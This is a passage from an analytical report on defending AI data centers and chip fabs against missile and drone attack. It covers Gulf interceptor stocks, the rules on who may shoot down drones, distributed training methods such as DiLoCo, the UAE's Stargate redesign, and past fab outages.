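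After March 10 the UAE stopped reporting how many weapons it had intercepted and reported only how many it had "engaged". By about April 8 that total was 520 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,221 drones, according to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad. Nobody can calculate a success rate from those numbers. Brian Carter of the American Enterprise Institute thought the UAE wanted to hide from Iran how many interceptors it had left, while Samaan suspected that stocks were running low, and both explanations could be true.

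The earlier figures are also in doubt. Bellingcat's *The War You're Not Allowed to See* (2026) identified several prominent cases in which Emirati authorities downplayed damage, described interceptions misleadingly or failed to acknowledge successful drone strikes. Cancian and Park report interception rates of 80 to 90 percent for some Gulf states and note that the United States had not independently verified them, though they match Ukraine's rates when it has enough interceptors. The counting method also overstates the defense's success because it leaves out drones that radar never detected.

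The true interception rate against drones was probably still high. Iran sent well over a thousand in nine days, and the damage from hundreds of hits would have been hard to hide in a country full of phones and watched by commercial satellites. A rate between 80 and 90 percent would fit the evidence about as well as 94 percent, and it would mean that two or three times as many drones got through.

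A national rate is also only a rough guide to any one site. Air defenses are denser around some places than others, and the UAE has not published how many drones approached Amazon's data centers or whether air defenses fired at the drones.

### Stocks and production

The successful interceptions used up missiles much faster than factories could replace them. The CSIS estimates for July are from Korte (2026) in *Stars and Stripes*, and the production figures are from Cancian and Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*.

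| Interceptor | US stock before the war | Left in July 2026 | Production per year | Planned production per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | About 2,330 | 759–827 | About 650 | 2,000 |
| THAAD | 452 | 234–278 | 96 | 400 |

Army Times (2026) reports that the Pentagon has not confirmed the estimates of what is left. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, said in July that the military had everything it needed for the campaign.

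About half of new Patriot missiles go to the United States and the rest to its allies. At 325 a year, the United States would need more than four and a half years to replace the roughly 1,500 it had used by July. It received only 172 in fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026).

The government has ordered a large expansion of missile production. The Army's new Patriot contract is worth up to $58.6 billion and runs through fiscal 2032, and a seven-year THAAD contract is worth $35 billion, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Issues $35B to Lockheed for Missiles* (2026). The THAAD contract calls for 400 missiles a year by 2032. According to Giangreco's *Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics get framework deals to surge Patriot, THAAD production* (2026), the Pentagon made agreements with suppliers of missile parts in August, but Congress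 has to approve the money each year. Once funded, missiles still take years to build. Cancian and Park expected the 3,203 Patriots in the Army's 2027 budget request to start arriving in May 2029.

Some Gulf states used an even larger share of their Patriot interceptors than the United States did. JINSA estimated during the first phase of the war that Bahrain had used up to 87 percent, the UAE and Kuwait about 75 percent, and Qatar about 40 percent. It also observed that Iran had switched from large barrages to small, frequent attacks, which kept the defenders on alert and steadily drained their supplies.

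The UAE ordered 96 more THAAD interceptors in 2022, and Saudi Arabia is still waiting for part of an order from 2017. The United States appears to have moved its own orders ahead of its allies' in production, so a Gulf data center that opens in 2027 may have a launcher nearby but few interceptors.

### What a shot is worth

Korte puts the price of a Shahed at roughly $50,000 and a Patriot missile at about $4 million. The cost-exchange ratio is therefore 80 to 1, or 160 to 1 if the crew fires two missiles at each drone. (The earlier ratio of 114 to 1 assumed a $35,000 drone.) With a $3,000 interceptor drone, the ratio is 0.06 to 1, so the defender spends less than the attacker even if several interceptors miss.

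The ratio leaves out the value of the target. On a $30 billion campus with 52 halls, each hall, with its share of the equipment, is worth about $580 million. Firing a $4 million Patriot missile is worth the money if it lowers the chance of losing one hall by more than 0.7 percentage points, however cheap the drone is.

That calculation works for a single drone, but Iran can send hundreds. Four hundred Shaheds would cost about $20 million, and firing two Patriots at each would have used up all the Patriots the United States had left in July. A Patriot fired at a drone can't protect anything else later, and nobody can buy a replacement quickly at any price. Crews therefore keep Patriots for missiles that nothing else can stop and use cheaper weapons against drones.

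Cheap interceptors are also easier to make in large numbers. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* notes that the US Army gave up much of its short-range air defense after the Cold War, but that stocks of these cheaper weapons have grown considerably in recent years. A data center owner can therefore realistically aim for protection against drones within a few years, but protection against ballistic missiles will depend on how governments ration a scarce supply of interceptors.

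### Competition for the same missiles

Data centers that want air defense systems would have to wait behind many existing users. In the first three weeks of the war, almost 70 percent of the weapons that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or particular oil facilities, according to Cancian and Park. Harding (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia faces challenge of repeated and simultaneous attacks* that Saudi demand for Patriot and THAAD rose again in October with attacks by the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen. Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reports that Ukraine needs Patriots against nightly ballistic missile attacks and that some European countries are keeping theirs in case they need them. Taiwan also relies on Patriots.

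In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Cancian and Park see no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles, because Navy ships with suitable interceptors are usually too far away. They warn that low stocks may force the United States and its partners to take more risks. One such risk is firing a single interceptor at each missile instead of two. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success, this raises the chance that a missile gets through from 4 percent to 20 percent.

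A government that has to choose what to defend will probably put cities, air bases and drinking water ahead of data centers. That order would be hard to dispute in the Gulf, where most drinking water comes from desalination plants on the coast.

One option is to put data centers inside areas that the armed forces already defend. Marks argues in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that a data center is no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than a refinery or a desalination plant, both of which Gulf states have long defended. In this view, the main mistake is treating a 5 GW campus as ordinary commercial property. Sebastian Sons of the German think tank CARPO makes the same comparison in DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026).

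Sharing air defenses with nearby sites makes the most sense for the expensive layers. A Patriot battery can protect an area tens of kilometers across, so a campus inside that area benefits from radars, crews and launchers that the government has already paid for. Sharing helps less with guns and jammers, which reach only a few kilometers and have to be close to the buildings. It also doesn't add missiles, so if an enemy attacks a nearby refinery and the campus on the same night, the same launchers have to defend both.

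Air defense also has a mixed record at refineries. Marks cites the 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant and a nearby oil field, in which drones and cruise missiles halted 5.7 million barrels a day of production in one morning. Saudi Arabia had spent heavily on air defense but did not stop them. Its oil company recovered quickly because it had spare capacity and reserves, which a training campus usually lacks.

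### Building beside a military base

Stargate UAE, the first 1 GW phase of the Emirati AI campus, is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The base hosts American troops, which could make the area a target. But launchers for Patriot, THAAD and Cheongung-II were on display there in May 2025, so the campus may also benefit from some of the best air defense in the country.

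But the base is a target too, and Iran attacked it during the war. Weapons that miss and falling debris can land on neighboring sites, and a drone that loses its satellite signal to a jammer may come down almost anywhere. Base commanders will also want to protect their aircraft and troops first, so they may leave the campus next door uncovered if an attack saturates the defenses.

Building beside a base may also make the campus look more like a military site. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Gulf data centers became targets partly because Washington had made them useful to its military. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map purportedly showing its location.

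How much the base adds to the danger depends on the enemy. Iran had already hit commercial data centers that were not beside a base and had named Stargate UAE as a possible target, so the campus would have remained a target even if it were built elsewhere. In that situation, the extra air defense is probably worth more than the added risk, especially against ballistic missiles. A company with no military customers, in a country whose enemies had so far attacked only bases, would have good reason to build away from one. The UAE is adding interceptors and jammers to the project's design instead of relying on the base alone.

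### Who may shoot

In the United States, the owner of a data center may watch for drones but may not stop them. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a serious crime. Private companies also may not jam radio signals. According to Ernst, only the departments of Homeland Security, Defense and Justice and a few other designated bodies may jam, take over or shoot down drones.

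In December 2025, Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which extends the authority to act against dangerous drones to state and local police at places such as large public events and critical infrastructure. Officers must have federal training and use approved equipment. The act does not give private guards this authority. Ernst expects that most local forces will not be able to stop drones for years.

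The Federal Aviation Administration has also proposed a rule that would let owners of critical infrastructure apply for limits on drone flights over their sites. Public comments were due by July 6, 2026. These limits would help guards tell intruders from legal flights, but owners still couldn't shoot the intruders down.

These rules matter most in a surprise attack with small drones. A drone launched three kilometers away and flying at 60 kilometers an hour arrives in three minutes, probably before any police officer with the right equipment. In an open war, the armed forces could defend the campus under their own authority if they had air defenses available. Until the law changes, an American owner can usefully spend money on sensors, nets, and an agreement with the local police about whom to call.

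Alexey Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian cybersecurity company Positive Technologies, told Vesti in October that Russia had just relaxed its ban on selling anti-drone weapons to private owners. He did not identify the rule that had changed. Lukatsky said private companies had no air defense specialists, so they would have to train people and develop procedures from scratch. He expects data centers to add jammers and anti-drone guns to the screens they already use, though the equipment is expensive. He said they will still need the state's air defenses against missiles.

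Armed crews on private sites could shoot at a friendly aircraft or jam an army unit's radios. Companies would need a direct link to the military's picture of the airspace, and someone in the military would have to be able to order the crews to hold fire.

### What a national missile shield would add in the United States

The United States built its 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small nuclear attack by a country such as North Korea. If crews fired four at each incoming warhead, they could engage 11 warheads. The system was never meant to stop an attack by a major power such as Russia, which has well over a thousand warheads ready to launch.

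President Trump's Golden Dome plan is much more ambitious. His January 2025 order called for a defense of citizens and critical infrastructure against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, and the administration first estimated the cost at $175 billion. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles soon after launch. These interceptors would circle the Earth in low orbit, so most of them would be out of reach of a missile at any moment. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimated in 2025 that keeping one interceptor within reach of a single missile would take about 950 in orbit.

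Ground-based interceptors can protect only a limited area from cruise missiles. If one battery could protect everything within 40 kilometers, covering the mainland United States would take about 1,600 batteries. The Army has around 60 Patriot batteries, many of them overseas. The government would have to choose which places to defend, again weighing data centers against cities and bases.

For a campus in Wisconsin, better warning may be the most useful part of the plan. New satellites and radars that can follow low or maneuvering missiles would give everyone in the area a few more minutes of warning, even if no interceptor was available. Staff could use that time to take shelter, and the operator could copy the latest state of a training run to another site.

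Golden Dome would do little against small drones launched from a truck a few kilometers away. They would fly too low for most of its radars to detect, and its interceptors are not suited to shooting them down.

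## Spreading computing over many sites

Some weapons get past even a good air defense, so an owner may want to spread its computing over several sites. A company with 5 GW of computing on one campus could lose most of it in one night. If it had ten 500 MW sites instead, losing one would reduce its capacity by a tenth.

The performance the company loses depends on what it spreads. Stored data and a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are easy to copy. Running a finished model in several places is also fairly easy. Training a large model across sites is hard because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

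### Why several sites can fail at once

Suppose a company has six equal sites, and each is out of action 2 percent of the time for reasons unrelated to the others. The chance that all six are working is 0.98^6, or 88.58 percent. The chance that exactly one is down is 6 × 0.02 × 0.98^5, or 10.85 percent. The remainder is the chance that two or more are down together:

1 − 0.8858 − 0.1085 = 0.0057, or about 0.6 percent

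That is about two days a year, so a company with enough spare capacity to cover one lost site could run at full strength almost all the time. Three or more sites would be down together for about 80 minutes a year.

Yandex lost all or part of three of its six large data centers within four days. Multiplying the odds of individual failures works only when the failures are unrelated, for data centers as for a grid and its backup generators, and an attacker can strike several sites together. If an attacker strikes three of the six and has a 70 percent chance of disabling each, the chance of losing at least two is 78 percent. Reliability records don't help estimate that 70 percent, which depends on the weapons, the defenses and the distance.

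Spacing that protects data centers from accidents in peacetime may not protect them in war. Two sites 50 kilometers apart won't burn in the same fire, but the same drones can reach both. A site in another country may be out of range, or an enemy may leave it alone to avoid bringing that country into the war.

### Copies of data and weights

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. That fits on one disk drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send it abroad in under half an hour.

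To resume an interrupted training run, the developer needs a checkpoint, a fuller copy that also records the state of the training calculations. It might be seven times as large and take about three hours to send over the same connection. If the developer sent one every six hours, losing the campus would set training back by at most about nine hours. The developer would still have to find other chips to continue the run.

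Customers' files can be protected the same way, though a company may have far more of them. A backup protects only what its owner had copied before the strike, so a bank that copies its records once a day could lose a day of transactions.

Each copy of the weights stored abroad also adds a place from which someone could steal them, although encryption reduces the risk if the owner keeps the keys elsewhere. Some governments restrict sending public records out of the country. Marks recommends that Gulf states settle this in advance through contracts that let cloud providers move critical AI systems to secure facilities in allied countries within minutes. The contracts would specify the transfer methods and who has the authority to order the move.

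### Running a finished model in several places

Each question that a user sends to a model is a separate job, so any site with a copy of the model can answer it. Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, cites a Google demonstration that sent requests to clusters in the United States and Europe with less than 1 percent routing overhead. Distance adds little delay compared with the seconds that most chatbot answers take. Light takes about five microseconds to travel one kilometer of fiber, so a request to a data center 5,000 kilometers away spends about 50 milliseconds traveling there and back.

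The company needs spare chips at the surviving sites. Six equal sites that are each 80 percent busy could cover the loss of one. Losing two would raise the load on the others to 120 percent of their capacity. The company would then have to turn away about one request in six, give slower answers, or switch some users to a smaller model that needs fewer chips.

Users also need a working connection to the backup site. Most of the Gulf's international traffic passes through undersea cables in narrow waters. Marks notes that damage to four cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, which runs on Microsoft's cloud and the systems of the Emirati AI company G42, provides 950 government services, from license renewals to healthcare. A backup in Europe would be of limited use to Abu Dhabi if the cables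 failed at the same time as the local data centers. Marks recommends overland fiber, satellite links and some older systems that don't use AI.

### Training in lockstep over fast fiber

Training repeats the same step many times. Each group of chips takes a share of a batch of data and computes gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. The groups average their gradients, make the same update to their copies of the model, and start the next step together.

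The chips work in lockstep, so one slow part leaves the others idle, as Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Faults are common at this scale even in peacetime. A Meta training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *Agora* (2026).

The simplest way to train across several sites is to keep the lockstep and build very fast connections. Each site processes part of the batch, and the sites exchange gradients at every step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out how this might look for a 10 GW training run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites have 300 to 800 MW each, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber join them. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter,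 and with links that carry six million Gbps, one exchange takes:

4,800 km × 5 microseconds + (72 trillion × 16 bits) / (6 million Gbps) = 0.024 + 0.192 = about 0.22 seconds

The chips spend almost five seconds on each step, so even if they sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

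Companies already do this on a smaller scale. Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. Google had also trained its first Gemini model in more than one data center, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The network of the gigawatt-scale Prometheus cluster spans more than 100 kilometers, Lorica reports. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits the cluster with making Meta's Muse models possible.

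Microsoft has connected its new Atlanta campus to the one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, so that the two can work on one training job. It has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for this network. Microsoft says it spread the work across sites because land and power are short in any one place, though protection from attack would be a side benefit.

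Training in lockstep limits that benefit, because the run needs every site. If each of Epoch AI's 23 sites were down 2 percent of the time, all of them would be working at once only 63 percent of the time. The software can regroup and continue with the remaining sites, but the whole run stops while it does. Spreading the chips saves most of the hardware in an attack, but saving most of the training time also requires making the sites less dependent on each other.

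### Letting sites work alone

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way to do that. (The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication.) The method works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, which can be as many as 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, to show how far its copy has moved.
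4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site receives the updated model and starts another round.

With M sites, old weights θ_old and new weights θ_m at site m, the average difference is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

Subtracting Δ from the old weights would give a plain average of the sites' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' updates into the new one, and this produces considerably better models. If the sites share every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 500 times less data.

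Each exchange is still as large as before, so the network is idle for most of a round and then very busy. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) refines the method by dividing the model into parts and sharing them in turn while the chips keep working.

Both versions make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind version without this wait. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and leaves out any site that has stopped. When a stopped site comes back, it copies the current model from another site and rejoins. An operator preparing for an attack would want a spare copy of the central program in a different location.

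Google DeepMind used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model in four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Sending 12 billion 16-bit numbers at 5 Gbps takes about 38 seconds, which is far too long to wait at every training step. The method trained the model more than 20 times as fast as the conventional one would have over those connections. In a simulation with eight data centers, the sites needed 0.84 Gbps instead of 198 Gbps.

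Google also simulated hardware failures on 1.2 million chips and measured goodput, the share of the chips' time spent on useful training. Decoupled DiLoCo reached 88 percent. Douillard compares this with 27 percent for conventional training, but *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also gives 58 percent for conventional training that can drop failed chips and continue. The 58 percent figure is the fairer comparison, since large developers already have software that does this.

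These simulated failures were random, and the failed chips came back after a delay, whereas a missile can permanently destroy all the chips at one site. The researchers also tested the loss of whole sites, and training continued. Losing a site therefore mostly slows training. If one of eight equal sites is destroyed halfway through a 100-day run and isn't replaced, the other seven finish about a week late.

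### How much efficiency this costs, and how large the runs have been

Researchers disagree about how much worse models are when they are trained across many sites. Douillard and colleagues found in 2023 that training across eight sites worked as well as conventional training. A model trained with Douillard's newer method scored 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training, and the Decoupled DiLoCo team found about equal results for models of up to nine billion parameters. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), drawing on other research with DiLoCo, estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, so a developer would have to train about 1.5 times as long to get the same model.

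These findings may be compatible, because a third less computing often changes benchmark scores only slightly. But for a company in a close race, it would be a serious setback if a 100-day training run took 150 days. Lorica mentions a recent experiment on three supercomputers that also produced a worse model than centralized training.

| Training run | Parameters | Where | When the sites shared updates |
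|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's test | 340 billion | Two data centers, 1,000 km apart | Every step |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Many sites, over the internet | Every 100 steps |
| Google DeepMind's test | 12 billion | Four US regions | A part at a time, without waiting |
| Core Automation | About 32 billion | The United States and Asia | Less often than in ordinary training |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Many sites, over the internet | Less often, with compressed updates |

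According to Lorica, the AI company Core Automation connected its sites at 25 Gbps and reported slightly better results than its baseline. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join and that used more computing than any earlier globally distributed run. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest conventional ones.

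The methods that would best survive the loss of a site have worked on models much smaller than the leading ones. Google's researchers say the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, but they tested it only up to 12 billion parameters. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls the results for smaller models promising but finds a lack of clear measurements of how costs change at larger scale.

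Companies' shift toward reinforcement learning makes dispersion easier. In this method, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. Making the attempts is much like running a finished model, so distant sites can do it with a copy that is a few training steps out of date. The startup Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, and the machines making the attempts used four times as much computing as those doing the training. A developer loses less by spreading out when a larger share of its computing goes to making attempts.

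A company that lost all but one of its sites would also still have a lot of computing. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta campus alone could train 23 models a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### The UAE redesign

The largest known plan to disperse an AI campus because of an attack is in the United Arab Emirates. The original design put 5 GW of data centers on a single 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi. On September 11, 2026, Reuters reported that the government was quietly revising that design. Officials had begun the review soon after the first Iranian attacks. Six anonymous sources, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, described the review, and four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across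 the country.

Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of the project, is expected to go ahead on its original site with some changes to protect it from air attack. Its first 200 MW were due to start running in 2026. An industry executive and another person briefed on the plans said that the rest of the project would probably go to several other locations.

Three of Reuters' sources said that the redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Another expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Officials are considering putting some data centers underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but the northern and eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have mountains.

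G42, which leads the project, neither confirmed nor denied the redesign to Reuters. It said that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review to meet the security and resilience standards for infrastructure of this size. OpenAI said it was making good progress. The Emirati technology ministry, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond, and SoftBank declined to comment.

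Reuters could not find out how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how much the changes would affect the cost and schedule. Nobody has published the number of sites, their sizes or the distances between them.

A network of sites inside the UAE should work well for training. No two places in the country are more than about 600 kilometers apart, or three milliseconds by fiber, so the sites could train a model synchronously if the owner paid for enough bandwidth between them. But spreading sites within such a small area gives limited protection, because Iranian drones can reach every part of the country. Sites in the mountains would have less warning than those in Abu Dhabi because they are closer to Iran. Stargate UAE would also still hold a fifth of the planned capacity in one place, and Iran has already publicized its location.

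The redesign would make it much harder to disable the whole project in one night. It would do less to keep any one site running, so the plans presumably include concrete and interceptors for that reason.

### Germany's aircraft factories

Germany dispersed its aircraft industry during the Second World War. American and British bombers attacked its factories in 1943, and the government began to move work out of the largest plants. After much heavier attacks in February 1944, it put a special staff in charge of fighter production and sped up the moves. By a widely repeated count, Germany divided the work of 27 large plants among 729 smaller ones, some of them in tunnels and mines.

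German aircraft production rose despite the bombing. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, reported in 1945 that the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. It accepted more in March 1944, just after the heaviest attacks, than in January. Dispersion was only part of the reason. The industry also had spare capacity before the attacks, and many machine tools survived in buildings that the bombs wrecked.

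The moves also reduced output. Machines produced nothing while in transit, and each small plant needed its own tools, supervisors and stock of parts. The yearly totals don't show how large this loss was, because Germany was also expanding aircraft production and shifting it toward small fighters.

Dispersion also made the industry more dependent on transport. Parts that used to cross a factory floor now had to travel between towns, mostly by rail. The Allies bombed the railways much more heavily in the autumn of 1944, and the scattered plants had trouble getting parts. Fighter production fell after September. The survey concluded that the attack on transport was the decisive blow to the German economy as a whole.

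Fiber has a similar role in a training run spread over several sites. If the sites train in lockstep, a broken link would immediately stop the run unless the data could take another route. Sites using DiLoCo are less vulnerable than the German factories were, because each has a complete copy of the model and can keep training without the others. In INTELLECT-1, the sites worked alone for about 38 minutes between exchanges. If a break lasted for days, their models would drift apart and the developer might have to discard some of the work.

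### More sites to guard and connect

Dividing a campus into smaller sites with the same total area lengthens the boundary that must be guarded. If the UAE's 26-square-kilometer campus were a square, its fence would be about 20 kilometers long, while ten smaller squares would need about 65 kilometers in total. Each site would also need its own guards, sensors and repair crews. A gun crew at one site can't help defend the next, so an enemy that concentrates its drones on one site may overwhelm the few guns there. A defender with little air defense may do better with three well-protected sites than with ten poorly protected ones.

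Sites that share a power line, a gas pipeline or a fiber route can also fail together. Suppose the six sites in the earlier example, besides failing separately, all depended on one grid that failed 1 percent of the time. The chance of losing two or more at once would rise from 0.6 to 1.6 percent, even with no attack. The owner can check for such links before buying land, and should check for shared software too, which caused trouble in Amazon's third UAE zone.

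Spreading computing over many sites doesn't necessarily hide it either. Transformer reports concerns that decentralized training could make it harder for governments to track who has enough computing power to train leading models. But Epoch AI thinks large data centers joined by dedicated fiber would still be easy to track, and an enemy with satellites could presumably also find them.

Small sites lose some of the economies of scale that lead companies to build large campuses. Epoch AI expects companies to choose single campuses where they can, because distributed training is more complicated and each new location has its own permits, rules and shortages of skilled workers. Electricity shortages, however, favor dispersion. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) finds that utilities more readily promise power to several small sites than to one multi-gigawatt campus,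 and that the sites can apply for their grid connections at the same time. The paper also points out that distributed training adds no chips. Spreading computing more widely would therefore not narrow the gap between Europe, which had about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, and the United States, which had 1.4 million.

Very small sites have trouble with the grid too. Lorica considers replacing a 1 GW campus with forty sites of 25 MW. In a simulation of San Francisco, two AI sites with a total demand of only 11 MW overloaded a transformer. Half of 55 utility pricing plans already treat a customer of 25 MW or less as a large one, so each of the forty sites might face many of the same rules as a big campus, as well as objections from its own neighbors.

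## Protecting chip factories

A chipmaker can't spread a fab over ten small sites the way an AI company can spread its computing. Every silicon wafer goes through the same long series of machines, so each small fab would need a full set. Fabs also stop more easily than data centers, and a power cut of a few minutes can disrupt a fab for a month.

### What a fab needs

Most chipmaking happens in a clean room, where fans push filtered air down through holes in the floor. TSMC designed the first three sections of its Fab 18, in Tainan, with more than 160,000 square meters of clean room, or about 40 acres. The cleanest grade of room allows only ten particles of 0.1 micrometers or larger in a cubic meter of air. Wafers travel between machines in sealed boxes, which partly protect them if the air gets dirty.

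Builders use very thick concrete slabs to keep a chip factory's floor almost perfectly still. A strict standard for chipmaking limits vibration to about 3 micrometers per second, roughly a thirtieth of what a person can feel.

TSMC uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and its chipmaking machines need a steady supply. An industry standard requires such machines to keep running if the voltage halves for a fifth of a second, but a longer dip may stop them in the middle of a step.

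A large fab can use tens of thousands of tonnes of water a day, much of it purified until it barely conducts electricity. Nitrogen arrives continuously by pipe, and more dangerous gases come in cylinders. In September 2025 a power failure at a gas supplier stopped production at TSMC's Arizona fab for hours and ruined thousands of wafers, according to the technology journalist Tim Culpan.

An advanced wafer goes through more than 1,000 steps in about three months. If a share p of the chips survives each step undamaged, the share that survives n steps is:

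Yield = p^n

If 99.99 percent of chips survive each manufacturing step, about 90 percent survive 1,000 steps, but if the rate per step falls to 99.9 percent, only 37 percent do. A fab that restarts with slightly dirtier air or slightly misaligned machines could therefore run at full speed and produce mostly scrap.

Because chips go through a long sequence of steps, a small loss of equipment can also stop a fab's production. A fab that loses 5 percent of its machines produces nothing if those include every machine that can do one particular step. A data center that loses 5 percent of its halls loses only about 5 percent of its computing.

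A stoppage also endangers the wafers already in production. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one has 60,000 in progress. Once finished, these would sell for more than $1 billion in total, at around $18,000 per advanced wafer.

### What accidents have done to output

| Fab and date | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, South Korea, March 2018 | Power cut of about 30 minutes | Up to 60,000 damaged wafers, by press estimates |
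| Toshiba Memory and Western Digital, Yokkaichi, Japan, June 2019 | Power cut of 13 minutes | About a month to return to normal; Western Digital alone lost about 6 billion gigabytes of memory chips |
| Samsung, Austin, Texas, February 2021 | Shutdown during a winter storm | About six weeks to return to near-normal; 71,000 wafers affected |
| Renesas, Naka, Japan, March 2021 | Fire in about 5 percent of the clean room | Four weeks to restart and 14 to reach full output |
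| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Magnitude 7.2 earthquake | Loss of about NT$3 billion ($90 million) after insurance |
| TSMC, Taiwan, January 2025 | Magnitude 6.4 earthquake | Loss of about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance |

Earthquakes in Taiwan are the best evidence of what a near miss by a missile or bomb might do to a fab. After the 2024 earthquake, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines working again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. The weaker 2025 earthquake cost more, probably because it was closer to the fabs in Tainan. Shaking stops production, but a well-prepared owner can restart a fab within days if the building is intact.

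Fire did much more lasting harm at Naka, where soot spread well beyond the flames. Blast damage to a clean room would probably resemble the damage from that fire more than earthquake damage, because the blast would let in dust and smoke as well as shake the machines.

### Chip plants in wartime

Intel's Fab 28 at Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, is a few tens of kilometers from Gaza. In October 2023, Intel's then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said its Israeli teams had kept operations going despite the war, Latin Times reported. On March 31, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named Intel among 18 technology companies they would target, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026).

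On October 14, 2026, the neck of a gas cylinder exploded while workers were unloading it from a truck at Intel's Fab 28 in Kiryat Gat, killing two of them. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) calls the damage from the accident the worst documented at any Intel factory. Intel closed the fab for two weeks and then had to check which wafers inside were still usable. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* reports that Intel expected to lose about $600 million in revenue over two quarters, or more than $40 million for each day of closure.

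Fab 28's survival is weak evidence that Israel's air defense works, because nobody has shown that Iran or Hamas aimed anything at it. Intel has stayed in Israel despite the war. The company froze construction of a new fab beside Fab 28 in 2024, and Globes' *Treasury cancels Intel grant* (2026) reports that Israel withdrew a 1.3 billion shekel grant in July. But NEWSru.co.il's *Intel возобновил работы по строительству нового завода в Кирьят-Гате* (2026) reports that construction has restarted, citing drone footage that the research firm SemiAnalysis published on December 2.

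The Kremniy El plant in Bryansk, Russia, which makes chips for Russian missiles and air defense systems, has suffered much more in the war. Liubov Tsybulska, who runs a Ukrainian nonprofit, writes in *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory* that the plant used a 500-nanometer process, which was current in the mid-1990s. Chipmakers name each generation by a size in nanometers, and smaller numbers are newer. The plant could probably tolerate more dust and vibration than a TSMC fab.

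Ukrainian drones attacked the plant repeatedly from 2023. *One of Russia's largest microelectronics manufacturers halts operations temporarily* (Artemchuk, 2024) says the plant reported power outages and a break in its production chains after an attack in October 2024. RBC-Ukraine reported that the plant's director complained to the press about the difficulty of buying spare parts. The plant was working again by January 2025, when six drones hit it and halted production again. *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2025) says they disrupted the power supply and assembly lines. Kuzan, an analyst, told Euromaidan Press that the plant had recovered fairly quickly from the earlier strikes.

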